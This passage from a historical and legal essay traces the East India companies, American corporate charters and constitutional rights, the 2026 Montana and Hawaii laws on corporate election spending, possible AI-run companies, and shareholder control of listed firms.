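The VOC remained useful to the Dutch state for a long time. It could supply a reserve navy, and it paid 1.5 million guilders to renew its charter in 1647, according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. But Britain captured many of its ships and trading posts in the war of 1780–84, and the company depended on public support from then on. After the old Republic fell in 1795, the new government replaced the directors, let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, and took over the company's territory and its debts of more than 100 million guilders.

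### The English route to permanent capital

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600. It had a monopoly on English trade with Asia but, as *The Rise of the Company-State* notes, no explicit power to wage war or conduct diplomacy. Members at first financed each voyage separately and later subscribed to stocks that lasted several years. Whenever a stock ended, the company had to persuade people to invest again. Petram gives this as one reason English shareholders had more rights than Dutch ones.

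Historians usually date the English company's permanent capital to 1657, when Oliver Cromwell granted it a new charter. Watson dates the board's duty to a permanent fund to the same year. Jennings (2025), in *Transition to a permanent capital*, thinks 1657 is too early. Under their agreement of that year, investors could withdraw their money after seven years, and in 1664 the directors discussed what to do if many did. Jennings argues that a new agreement in March 1665 removed this right. From 1668, anyone who bought shares had to swear to abide by the new agreement.

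There is better evidence that talk of withdrawal stopped after 1665 than there is about how this happened, because Cromwell's charter is lost and the 1665 agreement survives only in a summary. But if Jennings is right, the English shareholders locked in their own money and could have voted to release it.

That vote was unlikely because each £500 of stock carried one vote. By 1671 about 38 people held some 40% of the votes, while nearly half of the 550 shareholders had too little stock for a vote of their own. The largest holders were typically rich London merchants, many of them directors, who wanted the company to last. The company had acquired Bombay in 1668, and ten years later it had £60,000 in fixed capital there, which it could not easily have turned back into cash. So English shareholders' capital ended up locked in too, even though they could vote, unlike the Dutch shareholders.

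### A tax collector with shareholders

In 1661 Charles II gave the company the power to make war on non-Christian rulers, but it lost badly when it fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s. Its major conquest was in Bengal. Siraj ud-Daula, the *nawab* (ruler) of Bengal, seized the company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, a company officer, recaptured it and then plotted with the nawab's bankers and commanders to replace him. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000 defeated a far larger army, much of which stood aside. The new nawab, Mir Jafar, rewarded Clive with £234,000.

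In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa in return for a fixed yearly payment. Clive predicted a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, about half the company's share capital of £3.2 million. The company could now use Indian taxes to buy Indian cloth for sale in London and to pay Indian soldiers to conquer more territory. Its army had about 150,000 men by 1805. By 1857 it had well over 200,000, and the company's Indian revenues were around £30 million a year.

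Its share of trade is harder to establish. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* puts the English share of Asian trade at a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two thirds in 1820. The last figure overstates the company's share, because other British merchants had been free to trade with India since 1813. Chesterman, in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), repeats a popular claim that the company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. This is implausible, because the company traded mainly between Britain, India and China.

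A letter from London took about six months to reach India, so the directors might wait more than a year for an answer. They paid their employees low salaries and let them trade within Asia on their own account. After Plassey, many employees used the company's exemption from Bengal's internal customs duties for their own goods, which undercut local merchants and cost the nawab revenue. A parliamentary committee later found that employees had accepted more than £2 million in presents from Bengal's rulers and nobles between 1757 and 1765. Shareholders received none of this money but bore part of the cost of the wars that followed.

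In 1769 the rains failed, and famine spread across Bengal. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought a third of the population had died. That would be about 10 million people, though some modern estimates are far lower. The company gave little tax relief, and in many places survivors had to pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. Hastings reported that net collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768 because officials had kept them up by force.

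Shareholders in London had meanwhile raised their dividend from 6% in 1766 to 12.5% in 1771, relying on Clive's forecast of a surplus. The surplus was much smaller than forecast because the army cost more than expected. Employees were also sending their fortunes home by paying cash into the company's treasury in Bengal in exchange for bills that the London office had to pay. When a banking crisis hit London in 1772, the company had warehouses full of unsold tea and could not pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and let it ship tea directly to the American colonies, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

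### Friends in Parliament

The English company had been buying political support for decades. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent more than £80,000 in 1693 alone on presents to people who might help it keep its monopoly. Lending to the government was a legal way to buy support. In 1698 a rival group of merchants obtained its own charter by lending the state £2 million. The two companies merged, and by 1744 the combined company had lent £4.2 million in return for charters and extensions. The state would have had to repay this money to end the company's privileges.

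Directors could also give out well-paid jobs in India, which politicians wanted for their sons and nephews. By the 1760s perhaps a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned company stock. Some men who had grown rich in India bought seats, and Clive sat in the Commons with a small group of followers. From 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year to keep Bengal's revenues, so even ministers who disliked the company had an interest in its profits.

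The government influenced the English company in turn. In the 1760s ministers helped rival shareholder factions win elections for directors. The factions bought large blocks of stock and divided them among friends in £500 lots, each of which carried a vote.

### Taking back control, act by act

Parliament removed the company's powers in the following order.

| Act | What the company lost | What it kept |
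| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulating Act, 1773 | The right to keep its Indian affairs from ministers; the choice of the first governor-general and council | Its territory, army, trade and most appointments |
| India Act, 1784 | The final say on government, war and diplomacy | Its trade and most appointments |
| Charter Act, 1813 | Its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea | Its monopoly on trade with China; the administration of India |
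| Charter Act, 1833 | All of its trade | The administration of India, under ministers' supervision |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | Its territory, army and administration | A legal existence, mainly to pay dividends |

The 1773 act also doubled the stock a shareholder needed to vote, to £1,000, which made it harder to pack elections. It let ministers see the company's letters from India but did not let them issue orders. The events in the letters were half a year old by the time ministers saw them.

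Charles James Fox proposed a much stronger measure in 1783, under which commissioners named by Parliament would have run the company. Opponents warned that whoever controlled the company's appointments could use them to secure a permanent majority in the Commons. George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill, then dismissed the government. William Pitt's act of 1784 was a compromise. The directors kept control of most appointments, but a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, could read and rewrite their orders on everything except trade. Shareholders could no longer overturn decisions that the Board had approved.

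Ministers then found that distance weakened their control over officials in India, as it had weakened the directors' control. The 1784 act declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Yet Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered or took control of a large part of the subcontinent, often before his superiors in London knew what he was doing.

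Merchants and manufacturers outside London pushed hardest for the acts of 1813 and 1833, because they wanted to trade with Asia themselves. The company's shareholders lost this fight but still did well. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed them an annual dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000, and charged it to the taxpayers of India. The company no longer traded, and its stock was now close to a government bond.

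In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament responded with the 1858 act, which, as Chesterman explains, transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown and replaced its directors with a minister answerable to Parliament. The company was dissolved only in 1874, after the government arranged to buy out the shareholders at twice the nominal value of their stock. Chesterman mistakenly says the 1858 act dissolved it.

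Parliament took 85 years to strip the company of its powers, though it could legally have done so sooner. The company's charter came up for renewal about every twenty years, and Parliament could have refused each time. But it would then have had to repay what the government had borrowed from the company, take responsibility for the company's debts, and find people to govern India. It would also have had to decide who got the company's jobs, an issue that had brought down a government in 1783. Removing one power at a time avoided most of these problems, and an act was easier to pass when merchants outside the company stood to gain from it. The last step offered merchants no such gain, and Parliament took it only after a rebellion had shown that the company could not hold India on its own.

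The state had authority in Britain that the company lacked. The company's army was at times larger than Britain's, but it was on the other side of the world. The directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, and the officers had families and property in Britain. In 1773 the company also needed a loan so large that only the state could provide it. When the company's forces passed to the Crown, thousands of its European soldiers protested, but they wanted a bounty or a discharge, not to save the company.

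### Merchants, arms of the state or states

The three questions about ownership have different answers in Europe and in Asia. In Amsterdam, directors chosen by city governments decided how to use the VOC's capital. In London, shareholders elected the directors, who had to obey ministers on political matters after 1784. In Asia, Coen, Clive and Wellesley often committed the capital before explaining their decisions. Shareholders received dividends, but the VOC's directors took their commissions, English employees made private fortunes, and both states took payments for renewing or tolerating the companies' privileges. Once the capital was permanent, no shareholder could take it away from either company, but the state could, and eventually did in both cases. The people of Banda and Bengal had no say in this, although much of the wealth came from their land and taxes.

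Historians disagree about what kind of organisations the companies were. Gelderblom and colleagues see the VOC as a hybrid, a private company with a public task. They compare it to the Dutch admiralties, the local boards that ran the navy, because it answered chiefly to the States General. On this view, the directors escaped their shareholders' control only by answering to the States General, which was more powerful than the shareholders.

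Stern (2011), in *The Company-State*, argues that the English company was a kind of government from early on, and not only after Plassey, when traders became rulers in the traditional account. It collected taxes, looked after public health, founded colonies and made war well before 1757. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, agrees that historians had mostly left the period before Plassey out of their debates about British rule in India. The politician Edmund Burke called the company "a state in the disguise of a merchant" in 1788, and Thomas Macaulay told Parliament in 1833 that it was strange for a society of traders to govern an empire.

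Stern's description fits the English company before 1784 better than it fits the VOC, whose charter placed it under the States General from the start. But the English company was not independent either. It taxed and fought in Asia like a state, but it could exist only under a charter that its home government could decline to renew.

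## American corporations and their constitutional rights

The first American corporations, like the East India companies, could exist only if a government chose to grant them a charter. During the nineteenth century the states let almost anyone form a corporation and dropped most of the limits on corporations. From 1809 the Supreme Court also allowed corporations a growing list of constitutional rights, which they could use against the governments that had created them. In 2026 Hawaii's legislature and Montana's voters tried to withdraw corporations' power to spend money on elections.

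### From special charters to general laws

In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation had to persuade a state legislature to pass an act creating it. The act, called a *special charter*, usually allowed one kind of business, such as running a bank or a toll bridge. It often capped the company's capital and set an expiry date. Anything the company did outside its charter was *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers", and a court could declare it void.

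Special charters, which legislatures granted one at a time, invited favouritism. Legislators could sell their votes, and a bank that already had a charter had good reason to lobby against a second bank. A *general incorporation act* lets anyone who files the right papers and meets the conditions form a corporation. New York passed an early one in 1811, for makers of textiles, glass, metals and a few other goods, and Connecticut opened incorporation to any lawful business in 1837. From the 1840s, states began to ban most special charters in their constitutions.

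At first, many general incorporation laws kept the old limits. In a dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. Massachusetts capped manufacturers' capital at $1 million until 1899. He also listed the fears behind such limits, including the fear that corporations' capital and perpetual life would bring "evils similar to those which attended mortmain".

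### New Jersey sells a better charter

A corporation generally could not own shares in another corporation unless its charter allowed it, and this was the most troublesome limit for anyone building a very large business. In 1882 the owners of Standard Oil got around it by handing the shares of their companies to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the Ohio company out of the trust in 1892.

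From 1888, New Jersey offered companies more favorable terms through a series of acts that let its corporations buy and hold shares in other companies. It included these provisions in a general revision of its company law in 1896.

| Limit | New York's act of 1811 | New Jersey's act of 1896 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | A short list of manufactures | Almost any lawful business |
| Capital | At most $100,000 | No maximum |
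| Duration | At most 20 years | Unlimited, unless the founders chose a term |
| Shares in other companies | No general power to own them | Allowed |

A *holding company* exists to own other companies, and it reduces the cost of controlling them. Buying a bare majority of a railway whose shares are worth $100 million costs a financier about $51 million. If a holding company owns that 51%, the financier needs only 51% of the holding company, which costs about $26 million. Adding a second holding company above the first reduces the cost to about $13 million. The laws that allowed holding companies also meant that a corporation's shareholders no longer had to be people.

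Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the others in 1899. J. P. Morgan put together U.S. Steel in New Jersey in 1901. It had capital of about $1.4 billion, 280 times the maximum New York had allowed in 1890.

New Jersey charged each new company a fee and then an annual tax, and this money soon paid for much of the state's budget. Delaware copied the law in 1899 and charged less. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, pushed through antitrust laws that banned new holding companies of this kind, so companies went to Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of Wilson's laws within a few years, but the business did not return. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies now have Delaware charters. Delaware also has rivals, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

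A strict state could do little to stop companies from getting their charters elsewhere, in what Brandeis described as a race among the states "not of diligence but of laxity". A company with a Delaware charter can run its factories in New York, and New York's courts will generally apply Delaware law to disputes between its shareholders and directors. If New York had kept its limits on company size, it would have lost charter fees without making companies smaller.

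Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether this competition is bad for shareholders. William Cary thought it was, because managers choose the state of incorporation. Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers have a reason to choose good ones. Winter's argument has some force, but it covers only people who buy shares. The old limits on size and duration protected everybody else, and neither managers nor investors had any reason to preserve them. Much the same competition later led American states to drop their limits on perpetual trusts.

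Federal antitrust law replaced some of the limits on corporations that the states had given up, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil. But antitrust law covers monopoly and restraint of trade, and it doesn't stop a company from becoming very large across many markets or from lasting forever.

### Three ideas of what a corporation is

Lawyers have used three theories to decide which rights a corporation should have. If a corporation is a *creature of the state*, it has only the powers that a charter or statute gives it. If it is an *association of people*, its members should not lose their rights by acting together, so a court can consider the rights of the people behind the corporation. The German jurist Otto von Gierke defended a third theory in the late nineteenth century, that an organised group is a *real entity* with a will of its own, which could have rights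 that came neither from the state nor from its members.

In 1926 the philosopher John Dewey argued that each of these theories had been used for opposing purposes. The Supreme Court's decisions support his argument, since the justices have often used two of the theories in the same case.

### Courts, contracts and property, 1809–1906

*Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809) began when Georgia taxed the bank's Savannah branch and state officials took silver from it to cover the tax. The bank wanted to sue in federal court, which was open to disputes between "citizens of different states". Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation was certainly not a citizen. The Court nevertheless let the bank sue because the people who composed it were citizens of Pennsylvania. This reasoning follows the association theory, which derives a corporation's rights from those of its members.

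Judging a corporation's citizenship by that of its shareholders was also impractical, because one shareholder from the same state as the opposing party could keep the company out of federal court. From 1853 the Court therefore presumed that all of a corporation's shareholders were citizens of the state that had chartered it, and allowed no evidence to the contrary. In theory, access to federal court still depended on the shareholders, but their actual citizenship no longer mattered.

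In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the college's royal charter of 1769 was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. New Hampshire had rewritten the charter to enlarge the college's board and bring it under public control, and the old trustees challenged the change. Chief Justice Marshall called the corporation a "mere creature of law" but denied that its creator could change the terms afterwards. The college had no shareholders and its original donors were dead, but Marshall reasoned that the corporation stood in the donors' place and protected their wishes.

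Justice Joseph Story pointed out in *Dartmouth College* that a legislature could reserve the right to amend a charter when it granted one. States began to reserve this right routinely, first in charters and later in general laws and constitutions. The decision therefore gives modern companies little protection. The campaigners in Montana relied on these reserved powers.

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, passed to protect freed slaves, says that no state may deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. California's constitution of 1879 let ordinary owners subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property but did not let railroads do so. The Southern Pacific Railroad objected that it was a person too. *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* (Winkler, 2018) recounts that the railroad's lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, had served on the committee that drafted the amendment.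 He told the justices in 1882 that the drafters had meant to include corporations, though no evidence shows that any of them did.

That case ended without a ruling. Another of the railroad's test cases, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, reached the Court in 1886. The railroad won unanimously, but on the narrow ground that officials had wrongly included fences in the assessment. The constitutional ruling appears only in the headnote, a summary written by the Court's reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, who had once been president of a railway company.

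Accounts differ on how misleading the headnote was. Winkler calls it wrong, while Karlan, in *Me, Inc*, describes the Court as having "casually affirmed" the railroad's argument. According to the blog AmericanStudier (2015), Davis wrote to Chief Justice Morrison Waite to check the note, and Waite confirmed that it reflected the Court's view but added that the Court had avoided the constitutional question in its decision. The justices probably believed corporations were covered, and Davis probably reported this belief as a holding, although the Court had declined to hear oral argument on the point and gave no reasons for it in its opinion.

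Justice Stephen Field then turned it into law in an unrelated 1889 case, writing that corporations were persons under the amendment and that the Court had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie* says Field knew it had not. Harkins also gives Field the main credit for making corporations persons under the Constitution. In 1912 the lawyer Charles Wallace Collins counted the Supreme Court's decisions under the amendment and found that 312 involved corporations and 28 involved Black Americans.

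Human beings sometimes benefited from the companies' arguments. Atkinson (2022) finds that *Santa Clara* and *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, which the Court decided on the same day, both grew out of the broad reading of equal protection that corporate lawyers had developed. *Yick Wo* protected Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco from discriminatory enforcement of a licensing law, and it remains a foundation of civil rights law.

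In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court relied on two theories of the corporation. A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade demanded a company's papers from one of its officers, who refused. The Court held that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination because it is a creature of the state, which may inspect its books to see whether it has abused its powers. But the Court also held that a corporation is protected against unreasonable searches because it is "but an association of individuals under an assumed name".

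### Speech and religion, 1978–2014

The early cases were mostly about money and procedure. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court extended corporate rights to politics. Massachusetts had banned companies from spending money to influence referendums that did not materially affect their business, and had declared that a vote on personal income tax never materially affected it. Two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against such a tax.

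They won by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, considered whether the First Amendment protected this kind of speech, and avoided the question of whether a corporation has the same right to speak as a person. He concluded that the speech's value to the public did not depend on who was speaking. On this reasoning, the right exists largely for the benefit of listeners, so justifying it requires none of the three theories of the corporation. In dissent, Justice Byron White argued that corporations owed their wealth to advantages the state had given them, and that the state "need not permit its own creation to consume it".

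*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned a non-profit corporation that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their own funds for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Court struck down this restriction by five to four, along with the ban on independent corporate spending for or against candidates. Corporations still may not give directly to federal candidates. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on listeners' need for information and the idea that corporations are associations of citizens. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

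In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives in employees' health insurance. The company won by five to four. As Buccola (2016) notes, the decision rested on a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, not on the Constitution. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect the humans who own, run and work for them, and that corporations "cannot do anything at all" apart from those humans.

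### Derived from people, or won by lawyers?

*The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (Blair and Pollman, 2015) argues that the Supreme Court has usually given corporations rights because it saw them as groups of people whose own rights were at stake. That view fitted most nineteenth-century companies reasonably well, but by the end of the century it fitted the largest ones badly, and the Court did not adjust. *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* (Pollman, 2015) describes a doctrine that started as a limited way to protect individuals' property and contracts, then grew without any consistent explanation.

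Winkler's history is mainly about legal strategy. Railroads could pay for a series of test cases and hire a former senator to argue them. They needed only one favourable sentence that later judges could cite, even if it was in a headnote.

One way to test the first account is to ask whether the identity of the people behind the company affected the result. In *Deveaux* it did, since the bank had to show where its members were citizens. In *Hobby Lobby* it did too, because the owners were one family with shared beliefs, and the Court limited its ruling to closely held companies. In the cases decided between these two, it hardly mattered. In *Santa Clara*, the Court did not ask who the railroad's shareholders were. In *Bellotti*, Massachusetts argued that its law protected shareholders who disagreed with the company's politics. The Court rejected this, partly because shareholders could change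 the company's policy themselves or sue, though that is a lot to expect of someone who owns only a few shares.

The theory that corporations derive their rights from humans fits what judges wrote, but it has rarely limited which corporations got a right. Winkler's account better explains why so many of these cases reached the Court. It doesn't explain the corporations' defeats, since the companies in *Hale* had excellent lawyers and still had to disclose their records.

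### Montana and Hawaii try to take a power back

Montana banned corporate spending on elections in 1912. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by five to four in 2012 because of *Citizens United*, according to KPAX's *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*. The state's voters responded that November by passing I-166, which declared that corporations have no constitutional rights because they are not human beings, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana Corporate Contributions Initiative, I-166 (2012)*. A state cannot change the federal Constitution this way, and the measure had no practical effect.

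In 2025 a group led by Jeff Mangan, a former state commissioner of political practices, tried a different approach. If a corporation has only the powers its state gives it, the state could stop giving it the power to spend money on politics. Under the plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Transparent Election Initiative* (2025), the state would revoke every power it had ever granted to corporations, then grant back only those they need for business.

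The first version, a proposed amendment to the state constitution, failed because of this drafting. Montana's voters must be able to vote on each constitutional change separately, and the court found at least two changes in the proposal, one taking powers away and another granting them (Mabie, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court upholds AG finding that ballot issue is legally insufficient*). Two days later, the group filed I-194, which proposes an ordinary law instead. Business groups asked the court to stop that as well, but the judges unanimously refused to review it before the vote, according to News From The States.

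The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* sets out the full text of the initiative, which covers companies, non-profits, partnerships and some trusts, all termed artificial persons. Under the initiative, they have no legal capacity to spend money for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and any such payment is void. An entity that pays anyway forfeits limited liability, perpetual duration and its other privileges under Montana law, and can apply to get them back only after giving up the full amount it spent. News organisations and political committees are exempt. The initiative brings back *ultra vires* with a much harsher penalty.

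Montana voters approved I-194 on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34% (Buchanan, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). Opponents sued 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include several non-profits and the Montana Republican Party. The party is not a corporation, but it benefits from corporations' independent spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*).

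Both sides accept that Montana does not have to create corporations. They disagree about whether it may therefore create them without the power to spend on politics. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose work helped inspire the initiative, told Montana Free Press that no case has ever required a state to grant this power. The plaintiffs say the law is in effect a ban on speech.

The plaintiffs have the stronger argument under current law. Governments generally may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even a benefit the government could have refused outright. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not revoke an out-of-state company's licence for using the federal courts. In *Citizens United*, the Court rejected the idea that a state could require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for limited liability and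 perpetual life. Montana's law also covers companies chartered elsewhere, and it is hard to call a Delaware corporation Montana's creation. Moore is right that the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law drafted like this one, but lower courts have to follow its existing decisions, so I-194 will probably survive only if the Supreme Court issues new ones.

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, thinks I-194 infringes free speech and will not defend its constitutionality (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Unless a court intervenes, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

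Hawaii's legislature acted first, passing Act 11, which works in much the same way. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, follows two federal lawsuits against the act, one by a local think tank and one by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. By mid-November, the judge hearing both cases had not ruled on whether to block the act. Hawaii's attorney general has opposed the challenges but leaves office in December, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask the expected successor about defending the act. Campaigners in Colorado have filed a similar text with the state's General Assembly.

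Even if these laws survive, rich individuals could spend as much as before. Move to Amend, a group that wants to end corporate constitutional rights, supports the Montana plan but warns that these individuals might spend more to replace the lost corporate money. It also objects that corporations would keep all their other constitutional rights.

### If there are no humans behind the company

The creature-of-the-state theory applies unchanged to a company that is run by AI agents and has no human shareholders, directors or employees. If a statute let such a company own property and make contracts, the legislature could later use its reserved powers to narrow or withdraw that permission. Under *Hale*, the company could not refuse to hand over its agents' records by claiming a right against self-incrimination.

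The association theory would give an AI-run company without members almost no constitutional rights, because there would be no members whose rights it could assert. It could also have trouble getting into federal court, since federal courts still determine a limited liability company's citizenship from its members, as in *Deveaux*. Alito's reasoning in *Hobby Lobby* fails here as well, since this company could act without any humans. But a human founder who endowed the company for a stated purpose might give it an argument like the one in *Dartmouth College*, where the Court protected the wishes of donors who had died.

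If human shareholders own a company and AI agents only manage it, the association theory works about as well as it does for any listed company. A few human investors with no real influence might then be enough to secure constitutional protection for the agents' decisions.

The listener theory is more troubling. If a message's value to voters does not depend on its source, it should not matter that an AI-run company paid for it. But courts have not fully followed this logic. In 2012 the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that upheld the ban on election spending by foreigners living temporarily in the United States, although American voters might have learned something from them. The lower court reasoned that a country may keep people outside its political community from influencing its elections. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to AI agents with at least as much justification.

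Judges have only begun to consider machine speech. In 2025, a federal judge in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death let the chatbot company Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The real-entity theory would suit AI agents better than it suited railroad companies, since an agent can pursue a goal without a human making each decision. But none of the seven rulings depended on that theory alone, and a court that adopted it for AI would go well beyond them.

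Montana's I-194 applies to entities that owe their existence, legal status or limited liability to state law, and its main penalty is the loss of privileges the state has given them. It would cover a company run by AI agents, but an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet without a company would probably not be an artificial person under the law and would have no charter to lose.

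## The large listed company: who controls it and what its money buys in politics

*Citizens United* left American companies free to spend as much as they like on elections, and managers usually decide how to spend the money. They may spend it in ways that harm the shareholders, or they may serve the shareholders faithfully at the expense of workers, customers or taxpayers. A reform that eases one of these problems can make the other worse.

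### Control without ownership

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American corporations by who controlled them. These companies held about half the assets of all American corporations outside banking. Means's results became the core of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which he wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle.

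| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, with no dominant shareholder | 44% | 58% |
| A large minority shareholder or group | 23% | 14% |
| Someone using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of most or all of the shares | 11% | 6% |
| A receiver | 1% | Under 1% |

The legal devices included non-voting shares and pyramids of holding companies. At AT&T, U.S. Steel and the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the stock.

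Managers of such companies keep control because they nominate the directors and collect *proxies*, which authorise them to cast shareholders' votes. Lipartito and Morii describe an early example in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*. Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5% of AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner, and asked for a board seat. He complained that none of the eighteen directors owned more than 2,000 shares. But the directors voted the 36% of the stock held in the company's own treasury, so they could easily outvote him.

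Later scholars have questioned how typical this was. Berle and Means put many companies in the first row of the table only because they could find no large shareholder. Clifford Holderness's *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (2009) found that 96% of a representative sample of listed companies had at least one shareholder with 5% or more. Cheffins and Bank's *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2011) surveys this dispute and still considers the separation of ownership and control a reasonable starting point for large American companies. That seems right, because 5% of the votes does not amount to control, as Mackay discovered.

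### Takeovers and share-based pay

Managers who run a company badly risk a takeover. The share price falls, and an outsider can buy up the shares, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan (2001) report that nearly half of large American companies received a takeover bid in the 1980s.

Boards responded with the *poison pill*, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a certain level. Suppose a bidder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $10, and the other shareholders each buy one new share at $5 for every share they own. The company now has 180 shares. The bidder's stake drops from 20% to 11%, and its value falls from $200 to about $156. Few bidders will accept that loss. The rest have to persuade the board or replace it in a shareholder vote.

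In the 1980s, many states also passed laws that made takeovers harder. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) compared factories owned by companies incorporated in those states with nearby factories owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. After the laws passed, the protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profits fell.

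Share-based pay was supposed to give managers the same interests as shareholders. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy (1990) calculated that a chief executive's wealth rose by only $3.25 when shareholders' wealth rose by $1,000. Companies then began to pay executives largely in shares and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. This made managers care much more about the share price, but it also rewarded luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil executives' pay rose with the world oil price, which they did not control. The effect was weaker at companies with a large shareholder on the board.

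### The three largest index managers

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large listed American companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage most of the money in such funds. Savers own the funds, but the managers normally cast the votes that go with the shares.

Estimates of the three firms' holdings differ. Illian (2026), an investment director at a church fund, puts them at 15–16% of the S&P 500. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts them at roughly 20% of the American stock market. IR Impact (2025) reports that the firms hold more than 20% of market value and about 25% of voting shares, and are the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated about 20% of shares and 25% of votes, so Illian's estimate is probably too low.

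The three managers' share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many other shares go unvoted. Illian cites research that 71% of individual shareholders and 9% of institutions don't vote. In a hypothetical company, individuals own 30% of the shares, the three managers 20% and other institutions 50%. If those non-voting rates apply to shares, individuals cast 8.7 votes for every 100 shares, the other institutions cast 45.5 and the three managers cast all 20 of theirs. The three managers then cast 27% of the votes.

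Vanguard, State Street and BlackRock mostly vote with the board. In 2025 Vanguard supported 97.6% of executive pay packages, State Street 96.6% and BlackRock 94.0%, according to Illian, while the British manager Legal & General supported 9%. Goswami reports that when outsiders nominated rival directors that year, Vanguard voted for 8.6% of them, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. Other investors also tend to side with management. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) puts average support in 2025 at 95.6% for management's resolutions and 11.6% for shareholders' environmental and social resolutions, the latter down from 18.8% in 2023.

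Most resolutions are routine, and a board may drop a proposal that it expects to lose, so high support does not prove that the managers are neglecting their job. But an index manager has little reason to spend money on challenging a board. Suppose better oversight would make a company worth $100 million more. If the manager's funds own 8% of it, their savers gain $8 million, and a manager that charges 0.05% a year earns an extra $4,000 a year. In 2019 Bebchuk and Hirst counted 21 people at Vanguard who worked on voting and talks with companies, while its funds held shares in about 13,000 companies.

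Some fund managers now let savers influence how their funds vote. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million investors have chosen a voting policy for their share of certain funds, under a scheme that covers about $4 trillion of assets. Those investors are around 1% of Vanguard's customers. They choose from a short list of policies, one of which is to follow the recommendations of each company's own board.

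Index funds have concentrated scattered shareholder votes, as Berle and Means might have hoped, but they have rarely used those votes against company managers. The funds may have made managers safer in their jobs by replacing investors who would have sold to a bidder or backed a rival board.

### Anthropic's two controlling shares

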